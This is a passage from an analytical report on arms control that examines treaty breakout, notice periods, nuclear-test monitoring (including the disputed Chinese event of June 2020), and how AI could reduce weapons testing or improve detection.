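Daniel Coats, then the director of US national intelligence, gave the American account in a 2018 press briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia probably began developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s and finished its flight tests by 2015. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as if it were meant for a ship or an aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the two sets of flights allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Coats thought Russia also expected similar but legal missiles, tested at the same site, to disguise the violation.

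The short flights would not have made the missile legal. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test, but a cruise missile's as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. Negotiators had thus foreseen that a state might test a cruise missile at less than its full range, but a foreign radar cannot measure how much fuel a missile has left when it lands.

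Russia denies the violation. On 23 January 2019 its missile forces chief, Mikhail Matveyevsky, told reporters and foreign attachés that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, according to TASS's *Russia’s new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. He described it as an existing type of missile with a more powerful warhead and better guidance. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), from a website that tracks Russian nuclear forces, notes that the briefing did not address the alleged long flights from a fixed launcher, which were the core of the American case. The United States did not publish its tracking data, so outsiders could not determine which side was right.

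The evidence against Russia has since grown. Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters in October 2025 that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since late August, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). Reuters also quoted a Ukrainian official as saying one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia, but it can examine the wreckage, and its claim agrees with the American one.

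If the American account is right, the test ban failed to stop the missile because each flight resembled one that the treaty allowed. The United States still had warning, and raised the issue with Moscow in 2013. By late 2018, according to Coats, Russia had fielded several battalions. Washington spent most of those five years protesting, and the Department of Defense started its own research on such missiles, within the treaty's limits, only in 2017.

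Russia also took advantage of the rule for ballistic missiles. In 2012 its RS-26 flew about 5,800 kilometres, just far enough to count as an intercontinental missile, although several later flights covered only about 2,000. The Pentagon says that the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that Russia fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, is based on the RS-26. Russia could therefore do much of the testing for a banned type of missile without violating the treaty's literal terms.

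### Sixteen days to a test, years to a force

The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019 and suspended its obligations the same day, without waiting for the six-month notice period to end. A Pentagon spokeswoman quoted by ExecutiveGov said that factories would start making components for test missiles, work that would have been inconsistent with the treaty until that day. *U.S. to Test INF Treaty-Range Missiles* (Taheran, 2019) reports that officials announced in March that they would flight-test two missiles after the withdrawal took effect.

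The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. On 18 August the Pentagon fired a cruise missile from a mobile launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and it hit its target after flying more than 500 kilometres, according to DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019). Reif (2019) identifies the missile in *Treaty Withdrawal Accelerates Missile Debate* as a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, which the Navy had used for decades. The United States had destroyed an earlier ground-launched version under the treaty.

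The 16 days are a poor measure of breakout, because engineers only had to combine a proven missile with a different launcher after months of open preparation. Fielding took much longer. *US to Test INF-Range GLCM and Ballistic Missile* (Shaikh, 2019) reports an official's estimate from March 2019 that the Army could deploy the cruise missile within 18 months if the tests went well, but would need at least five years for a new ballistic missile. The day after withdrawal, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he would prefer to place missiles in Asia within months but that "these things tend to take longer than you expect" (Ali, 2019, *U.S. Defense Secretary says he favors placing missiles in Asia*).

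Esper was right. The Army received its first battery of Typhon, a mobile launcher that can fire the Tomahawk, in December 2022, and took it to the Philippines in 2024. A ban on tests alone would have delayed the weapon very little, but the ban on production and possession left the United States without a usable force for more than three years after it withdrew. The country was at peace and the Army chose to develop a new launcher system, so a frightened government could probably move faster.

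A state may need little redesign to break out of a treaty, as another missile shows. The Army designed its Precision Strike Missile for a maximum range of 499 kilometres, one below the treaty's limit. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the Army flew the missile more than 499 kilometres in October 2021.

After the treaty ended, President Vladimir Putin offered to limit fielding but not testing. Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until the United States did. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Cleobury suggests in an RSIS paper that the Oreshnik strike on Dnipro might not have happened if Washington had agreed to a moratorium on developing such missiles. But the pledge Liang quotes covered only deployment, so Russia could have developed the Oreshnik anyway. Moscow cancelled the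 pledge on 4 August 2025, three days after Putin said the missile was in serial production.

### How the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961, a set of parallel pledges with no notice period, ended with even less warning. President Eisenhower declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. France had made no pledge and began testing in February 1960, which gave the Soviet Union a grievance.

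On 10 July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for tests that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers, objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. By SIPRI's count it conducted 59 tests by the end of the year. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion.

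A series of 59 tests needs instruments, aircraft, crews and many finished devices, so much of the preparation must have happened during the moratorium.

The largest test of the series also shows that design could be quick long before AI. Sakharov's team started work on the 50-megaton bomb after the July meeting, reused a casing from an older project, and exploded it on 30 October, 16 weeks later. The bomb never entered service because it was too large to be practical.

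### What six months' notice is worth

Most arms treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but require it to give notice first.

| Agreement | Main subject | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1958–1961 | Nuclear tests | None |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space | 3 months |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit, among other things | 1 year |
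| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | 3 months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | 6 months |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles | 6 months |
| CTBT, 1996 (not in force) | All nuclear explosions | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | Numbers of strategic weapons | 3 months |

Under a test limit, designers can work throughout the treaty's life, including before the state gives notice that it will leave. Faster design lets the state decide later. If a design takes two years, a state that wants to test on the day it leaves must start 18 months before it gives six months' notice, and spies or budget documents might reveal the work. If design takes weeks, the state can give notice first and still have a design ready in time. Sandia's five months of work on Aires Tide would have fit within the INF Treaty's six-month notice period.

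The rest of the warning comes from testing and fielding. If a weapon needs 20 tests and a state conducts five a year, testing takes four years, and six months' notice adds an eighth to that. If AI cut the number of tests needed to six and cheap vehicles allowed 20 a year, testing would take less than four months. The notice period would then be longer than the test series, and extending it to a year would add more warning than the tests provide. AI therefore makes a longer notice period more valuable in a treaty, as long as states observe it.

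A state might not wait for a treaty's notice period to end before it stops complying. When the United States gave notice in 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, it also suspended its obligations. This gave it six months to build parts for forbidden missiles, though it waited until August to fly one. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 without withdrawing, and immediately stopped sending data and telemetry. A longer notice period would help little if states could suspend a treaty at will.

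### The end of New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps these weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the main limits for another year, but the United States did not respond before the treaty ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

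The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy the missiles it banned, but New START let them keep spare warheads in storage. A state can reverse a limit like New START's much faster, as the Federation of American Scientists estimates for the United States.

| Step | Possible increase in warheads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Load weapons onto bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
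| Add warheads to submarine missiles | 400–500 | Many months |
| Add warheads to land-based missiles and refill 50 empty silos | Up to 400 | Several years for the silos |

Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200–300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told senators that Russia could outpace the United States if both began adding warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Both countries already have the warheads and missiles, so they could add more without AI or testing, and a test limit could not replace New START's cap on deployed warheads.

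Nothing has replaced New START's limits. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning, President Trump said China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up.

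Some narrower limits on fielding remain. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1971 treaty bans fixing them to the seabed. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. Russia could design and build such a weapon, and even prepare the rocket, without breaking the Outer Space Treaty, and the launch that broke it would then take minutes.

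### Untested weapons in service

A test limit without a fielding limit could also put worse weapons into service, because a government that wants a weapon badly enough to field it untested would lose the best way to find its faults. The W47, the first warhead for American submarine missiles, went to sea in November 1960, during the moratorium. Its designers had worried that an accident might cause a nuclear explosion, but they could not test a safer design. Instead, they put in the core a neutron-absorbing wire that a motor would pull out before detonation. The wire made accidents less dangerous, but it grew brittle with age and could break, leaving the warhead a dud. At one point in 1966, officials thought three-quarters of the warheads of one version would not work.

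Supporters of test limits can reply that commanders will not rely on a weapon they doubt. This argument is strong for nuclear missiles meant for a first strike, where reliability matters most. But it works only if commanders know there is reason for doubt. The Navy carried the W47 warhead on patrol for years before engineers understood how many might be duds.

The reply is much weaker for cheap weapons. In Ukraine, soldiers kept using drones even when most of their attacks failed, because each drone cost little and the soldiers had nothing better. The reply also doesn't cover weapons that work but hit the wrong target. A missile that fails to launch mainly disrupts its owner's plans, but targeting software that mistakes a bus for an army truck kills the people in the bus, and the army may never learn of the error. Commanders may also trust AI more than they should. Kimball (2026), in *AI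 and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, although AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

For AI-enabled weapons cheap enough to lose, limiting fielding but not testing would be safer than limiting only testing. But it would let a state keep thoroughly tested weapons just short of deployment, as Russia did with the Oreshnik.

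## What must monitoring detect, and can it?

A limit on tests or fielding gives warning only if other states detect violations. Monitors must distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes and infer a missile's capabilities from its flight. AI may help analysts do this, but it may also mean there are fewer tests to detect.

### The four technologies of the test-ban network

The test ban's negotiators designed the International Monitoring System to detect nuclear explosions anywhere on Earth. The CTBTO runs the network from Vienna. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities, according to its executive secretary, Floyd (2026).

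| Technology | Planned facilities | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves through the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations, 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

When an explosion shakes the ground, analysts compare when the waves reach different seismic stations to calculate where and when it happened. Hydroacoustic and infrasound stations do the same for explosions in the sea and the air. These three technologies can reveal an explosion but cannot prove it was nuclear. Analysts need radionuclide stations for that proof. These stations catch the products of fission, especially xenon, a gas that can seep out of the rock after an underground test. The wind takes days or weeks to carry the gas to a station, so analysts use weather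 records to trace it back to the place the seismic stations identified.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. Seismic stations recorded it within minutes, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected xenon that analysts traced to North Korea. No station detected xenon after the 2009 test, and xenon from the 2013 test took 55 days to reach a station in Japan.

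Seismologists separate explosions from earthquakes partly by comparing compressional and shear waves. An explosion makes strong compressional waves because it pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes strong shear waves because rock slides along a fault. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) applied this comparison to six small earthquakes that followed the North Korean tests. At one South Korean station, the probability that each of the six did not belong with the explosions was more than 99.996 per cent. According to the paper, this result applies only to those aftershocks, and not to natural earthquakes in the same area.

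Comparing seismic waves can also clear a country suspected of testing. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near China's Lop Nur test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. Floyd has also rejected social media claims that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret tests, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

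### The threshold and the missing inspections

In October 2025, Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO, declared that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" (Floyd, 2025). Four months later, asked about an alleged Chinese test, he gave a detection threshold of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly three per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (Floyd, 2026). The first statement was too strong, since the treaty also bans explosions far below that threshold.

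The detection threshold varies by location. Seismologists know what signal an explosion at an old test site produces, so they can search for weaker signals of the same shape. In a 2020 study quoted in Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), Péczeli and Goodwin thought this might reveal new explosions at known sites down to a few tonnes or less.

A small explosion is hard to monitor because its waves fade into the ground's ordinary vibration before they reach many stations. Analysts then cannot locate it well, and mining blasts and minor earthquakes of that size are common. A state can weaken the waves further by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, a method seismologists call decoupling. This is risky for the state. According to Liang, the National Academies concluded in 2012 that anyone who tried it would face a difficult technical problem, because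 they would be uncertain how much the chamber would muffle the explosion.

The treaty allows on-site inspection of doubtful events. A member may request one, and 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve it within 96 hours. Inspectors should arrive within six days of the request, while short-lived gases are still present and the rock is still settling. They could search for xenon and aftershocks, and for hidden cavities by measuring small changes in gravity and electrical resistance, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). The CTBTO chose Namibia to host an exercise in 2026 where inspectors would practise with such instruments.

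None of this is available in a real dispute because the treaty is not in force. The executive council does not yet exist, and no state is obliged to admit inspectors. Osugi (2026) points out in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the procedures for demanding an explanation and states' voluntary notices of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes will also start only once the treaty enters into force.

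### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and used decoupling to hide them. He said one test took place on 22 June 2020 and that China had been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, but he offered no evidence in the speech (DiNanno 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*).

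Later that month, his colleague Christopher Yeaw cited a signal of magnitude 2.75 at a monitoring station in Makanchi, Kazakhstan, several hundred kilometres from Lop Nur. According to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he called it "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and said it didn't look like a mining blast. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence.

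The CTBTO first stated on 6 February that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that these data alone were not enough to determine their cause. Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention the two events at first. The statements are compatible, however, because the network can record a signal that is too weak to identify.

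NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that specialises in detecting nuclear tests, also found the signal. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated that the two events were equivalent to between 3 and 15 tonnes of TNT. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could not determine the location. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

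China's ambassador, Shen Jian, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had never violated the test ban and that the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests (Shen, 2026, *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*).

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, makes the best public case for the accusation. It interprets the first signal as an explosion in a chamber and the second as the chamber's collapse. Assuming that the chamber muffled the explosion, it revises the American estimate of about ten tons to a true yield of a few hundred tons. Since the chemical explosions in permitted experiments are smaller than that, it concludes that a nuclear explosion is likely, though it acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

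This reasoning is partly circular. The yield is too large for a chemical explosion only if a chamber muffled the blast, and the main evidence for a chamber is the second signal. CTBTO's published approximate coordinates also fit this explanation poorly. They place the two events about 59 kilometres apart and both more than 100 kilometres from the test site, but a chamber would collapse at the site of the explosion. The signals were so weak that the coordinates could easily be wrong by that much, but in that case they can't show that the explosion was under Lop Nur either.

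Inspectors would have faced the same difficulty. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so they could not have covered both sets of coordinates at once, let alone the test site as well.

Satellite images have not helped. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have used another part of the site, or tested in a tunnel without disturbing the surface. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive gas from the event. The public evidence therefore shows that something small happened in the region, but not whether it was an explosion. American intelligence agencies may know more, but other governments have to trust them on that.

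### Experiments in Nevada

On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel at its Nevada test site to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear test. The explosives contained tracers that scientists could follow as they would gas from a real test (NNSA, 2026). The scientists placed seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, gas samplers and weather instruments around the tunnel. They will use the measurements to check their models and improve the algorithms that search for explosions.

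The agency linked the experiment directly to the alleged Chinese test, which it described as established fact. It published no results, so outsiders cannot yet tell how far the experiment lowered the threshold. Rodgers and Bermudez note that the agency ran similar experiments between 2021 and 2023, and they suggest that the data might explain why the American accusation became much more definite. If so, publishing the comparison would strengthen the case without exposing human sources.

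Even much better seismometers would not settle disputes about the smallest forbidden tests. A hydronuclear test releases so little energy that from a distance it can look like a permitted subcritical experiment. But its chain reaction sustains itself and releases far more neutrons and gamma rays than the one in a subcritical experiment, which dies out, so detectors beside the experiment could distinguish the two.

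In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of the NNSA, offered to work with other countries on a system in which each would take radiation detectors to the others' subcritical experiments. The Arms Control Association says independent experts had recommended more openness at test sites in 2005, when some governments dismissed the idea as premature. Visitors who measured the radiation in detail might learn something about the host's weapon designs, so both sides would have to agree on detectors that show only whether the reaction stayed subcritical. The visitors would also see only the experiments their hosts declared.

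Hruby's proposal has not led to measurements. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited the other four recognised nuclear powers to observe in Nevada and that China and Russia declined. The agency showed P Tunnel to outside experts. One of them, Jeffrey Lewis, describes the visit in a podcast listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In October 2026, Washington was pressing Beijing to accept reciprocal visits, which would revive the approach.

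Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest a fallback in which the nuclear powers permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. That limit would be close to what the network can detect. But the National Academies found that tests of a few hundred tons allow partial development of new primaries, so the rule would be easier to monitor but would permit much of the work that a test ban should stop.

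### Following a missile

Monitoring a long-range missile test is much easier. American and Russian satellites detect the heat of the exhaust within about a minute of launch, and the missile's path over the first few minutes shows roughly where it is going. Radars on land and ships then track the objects the missile releases.

Gliders are harder to track than ballistic warheads because they fly lower. Ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so it can pick up an object at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres, typical of a ballistic warhead in mid-flight, from about 3,300 kilometres away, but a glider at 40 kilometres from only about 700. The United States launched two satellites in 2024 to test tracking such weapons from low orbit. Test flights are easier to track than attacks because a state usually uses the same test ranges, and other states can send ships and aircraft to wait nearby.

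Monitors can use launch notifications to know when to expect a missile test. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The agreement is meant to keep a test from looking like an attack. It is separate from New START and stayed in force when that treaty ended. China is not a party, but it has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009 and warned the United States before firing a missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

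A foreign radar can measure where a missile went, but telemetry reveals more about what the missile can do. For example, the missile's instruments report its acceleration, which analysts can use to calculate the weight it carries. Suppose the last stage's engine produces a force of 100,000 newtons, and telemetry shows an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared just before the fuel runs out. Dividing the force by the acceleration gives a mass of 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 800 kilograms, the missile is carrying 1,200 kilograms.

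Negotiators wrote three different telemetry rules:

| Agreement | Rule |
|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | No encryption that impedes verification |
| START, 1991 | Almost no encryption, and an exchange of recordings after every flight |
| New START, 2010 | An exchange of recordings for an equal number of flights, up to five a year |

The SALT II rule was weak because each side could decide which data the other needed. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much data, including data from tests of the SS-25, whose throw-weight the two sides disputed. START removed this source of dispute by requiring each side to share nearly all its flight-test data. New START required much less, partly because its limits did not depend on throw-weight, and it let the state that flew the missile choose which flights to share data from.

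The two governments lost most of this cooperation before New START expired. They stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia stopped sending data in 2023. The treaty's expiry in February 2026 ended the legal duty to resume cooperation, the right to 18 inspections a year, and the ban on hiding missiles from the other side's satellites or interfering with those satellites. It also left both states free to encrypt the data from every flight.

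This loss matters more if AI reduces the number of test flights. Designers who need only a few flights try to learn as much as possible from each, and foreign analysts who could read the same data would learn more too. Without a telemetry rule, the analysts may see six flights and know little about what the missile can do.

Satellites may also miss the tests that AI and cheap manufacturing make more common. Aires Tide, the AI-designed vehicle that the NNSA tested in May, fell from a balloon and produced no hot exhaust that missile-warning satellites could detect. A quota that covered component tests would need declarations and observers at the test ranges.

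### Factories, bases and silos

Monitoring production used to require people at the factory gate. Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, while Soviet inspectors lived near a plant at Magna, Utah. The first stage of the permitted SS-25 resembled that of the banned SS-20, so from 1990 the Americans could X-ray missile containers as they left Votkinsk. The inspectors knew what left the factory without having to see the assembly line, so the Soviets could keep most of its secrets.

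Commercial satellites have since let private researchers see military construction that only governments could see before. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, then at the Middlebury Institute, found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the Chinese desert. A few weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami. The builders had covered the silos with large domes to hide the work, but the domes were easy to recognise because they were evenly spaced, about three kilometres apart.

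The researchers found the silo fields more than a year before the silos could have been ready, which is the kind of warning a limit on fielding needs. But a picture of a closed silo does not show whether there is a missile inside. New START solved that problem with declarations and inspections, but no agreement has applied such measures to China. Mobile launchers are even harder to monitor, because they can move between one image and the next and fit inside ordinary garages.

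Images can also show activity without revealing its purpose. From above, a tunnel for subcritical experiments looks the same as one for nuclear tests. Renny Babiarz, an analyst who studies Lop Nur, told Science that two recently dug shafts there are "most likely" for nuclear explosions. SWP reports new tunnels, roads and explosives storage at the site, but notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites, where governments say they conduct only permitted experiments.

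### Fewer tests, fewer chances to catch one

A state that cheats must succeed every time, while its rivals need to catch only one test. If each secret test has a probability p of detection, and each detection is independent of the others, the chance of catching at least one of n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the result for programmes of different lengths. The probabilities are hypothetical.

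| Chance of detecting each test | One test | Six tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If monitors have a 30 per cent chance of detecting each test, they will almost certainly catch a state that needs 20 tests. If AI cuts that number to six, the state has a 12 per cent chance of escaping detection, and if it needs only one test, it will probably escape. To be as sure of catching a state that needs six tests as one that needs 20, monitors would have to raise their chance of detecting each test from 30 to 70 per cent.

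AI also reduces the time the other side has to respond after a violation is detected. If monitors have a 30 per cent chance of detecting each test, they have about an even chance of catching the cheater by the second. If they do, and the cheater conducts five tests a year, a programme of 20 tests has more than three and a half years left to run, while a programme of six has less than ten months.

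Using AI to run fewer tests does little to help a cheater avoid detection where monitors catch nearly every test. If monitors have a 95 per cent chance of seeing each intercontinental missile flight, even a single flight is likely to be caught. AI therefore weakens monitoring most for small nuclear explosions and component tests, which outsiders already struggle to detect.

The formula assumes that each test's chance of detection is independent of the others, which is doubtful in practice. A state would probably hide all its tests in the same way. If there is a 30 per cent chance that its rivals can detect every test hidden that way and a 70 per cent chance that they can detect none, 20 tests are no more likely to expose it than one. But once seismologists have identified one explosion at a site, they can search old recordings for weaker signals of the same shape, so one detection may uncover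 several earlier tests.

The value of p also depends on what counts as detection. The network detected the events of June 2020, but nobody could identify them from its data. For a treaty, p has to be the chance of getting evidence that convinces other governments, and how much evidence they need is partly a political question.

### What better software can find

Monitors can use AI too. Seismology suits it because analysts have already marked the earthquakes in decades of recordings. In 2020 Mostafa Mousavi and colleagues at Stanford University published Earthquake Transformer, a neural network that picks out the arrival of seismic waves. They tried it on five weeks of recordings from Tottori, Japan, and located about twice as many earthquakes as earlier analysts had, using fewer than a third of the stations. That matters for regions such as western China, where outsiders have few stations.

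Monitoring must detect seismic events and also tell explosions from earthquakes. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022) describes a program that does the second task by combining a neural network, which examines the recorded waves, with measurements that seismologists already trust, such as the ratio of compressional to shear waves. In regions that were not in its training data, the combined program did better than neural networks alone. A monitoring system needs to work in new regions because a secret test could take place somewhere with no previous explosions to learn from.

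Some of the largest gains come from methods that involve no machine learning. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched recordings from around Lop Nur for wave shapes matching those of 76 earlier events. He estimates this technique lowers the detection threshold about tenfold. In earlier trials, analysts checking its results confirmed enough missed events to lengthen the CTBTO's official list by 50 to 70 per cent.

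For 21 to 23 June 2020, the official list contained one event in the region, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's method found 30 events, twelve of them on 22 June. Two-thirds of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry, since earthquakes occur at all hours. He identified none as a nuclear test, and analysts have not yet checked the list by hand, so the method did not resolve the accusation. Lori Dengler, in a column published by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), guesses that AI is one reason the 2020 event is getting attention again, though American officials have not said so.

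The more events a program examines, the more false alarms it produces. Suppose it examines 10,000 small events a year, one of them a secret test, and wrongly flags one per cent of the others. Even if it detects the test, it will also produce about 100 false alarms, so an accusation based on the program alone would nearly always be wrong. Analysts could reduce the list with radionuclide data and satellite images, but for the last few cases they would need to visit the site.

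AI has also made searching satellite images faster. In 2017 Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find anti-aircraft missile sites in about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The network and the people who checked its results took 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours for analysts working without it, and were about as accurate. These sites had a distinctive layout, and the network had been trained on many examples. It would be much less useful for finding a new kind of weapon, and a state that knew how the software identified sites could change their layout.

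These results suggest that AI will improve the chance of detecting each test, perhaps considerably. It is uncertain whether this will make up for designers needing fewer tests. Software can extract more from a recording, but it can't recover a signal that never reached a station, and a single very small test may leave no other evidence to analyse.

### Scientists from both sides

Governments have found it easier to trust monitoring when their own scientists helped to build it. In 1976, at Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from East and West planned a network for a treaty that did not yet exist. They kept meeting through the 1980s, after the nuclear powers had stopped negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests. They also ran trials. In 1984 stations in 37 countries exchanged measurements, in 1991 they exchanged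 complete recordings, and in 1995 the group began continuous operations with a data centre near Washington. When diplomats finished the treaty a year later, they could adopt a system that Russian, American and many other experts had already used.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower dispute. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was stalled in the US Senate, where senators argued over claims that the Soviet Union had exceeded the treaty's yield limit. The two sides could not agree on how large the Soviet tests were, because the same explosion makes stronger seismic waves in some kinds of rock than in others.

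On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each team lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened, which gave a direct measure of the yield. Seismologists could then compare the yield with the seismic waves they recorded far away and correct their estimates of other tests.

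The treaty's new protocol, signed in 1990, gave each side the right to measure the other's largest tests in this way, and the Senate then approved the treaty. The experiment had helped by replacing an argument about cheating with a shared set of measurements, though improved relations with Moscow also helped. The task was easier than today's because it involved large explosions that both sides admitted.

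Nothing similar exists between the United States and China. Yeaw says China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, describes a 2020 American complaint that China had blocked data from its monitoring stations. Contacts between scientists have also become dangerous. Valerio and McCarthy (2026) report in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* that China has detained Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, on spying charges since November 2024.

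China could do much by itself to settle the dispute over June 2020. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told Science that China's earthquake agency runs a large seismic network and surely has recordings of the two events. Stations much closer than Makanchi could show where the events happened and whether they were earthquakes. China has kept most of that network's data from foreign scientists.

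## Why would states accept or refuse such limits?

A government may refuse a test limit even if it trusts its monitors, because the limit would favour a rival or the monitoring would expose its own secrets.

### Leaders and laggards

Governments negotiate over weapons partly to reduce danger and cost, and partly to gain an advantage over their rivals. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements served several of these aims at once, so governments could sign even when they disagreed about the purpose.

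A state that leads in a weapon may favour a test limit to keep others from catching up, or refuse one because it expects to pull further ahead. American officials took both positions in 1963. President Kennedy wanted a test ban partly to keep China and other countries from getting the bomb. The Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could gain or keep superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

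A state that is behind may see a limit as making its inferiority permanent, or as a pause that holds the leader back. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said in late 1961 that his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead. China regarded the 1963 test ban treaty as aimed against it, did not join, and exploded its first nuclear bomb the following year.

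AI makes the decision to accept or refuse limits more consequential because a lead in AI could become a lead in many weapons at once. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the United States and China could both gain from early warning of each other's progress in AI if neither expects a small lead to last. But a leading state that expects its advantage to become decisive has no reason to accept even monitoring.

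The two countries' interests also differ from weapon to weapon.

| Limit on tests of | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives | Keeps its lead in test data | Cannot prove compact new warheads |
| New hypersonic missiles | Stays behind in missiles in service | Keeps its lead in missiles in service |
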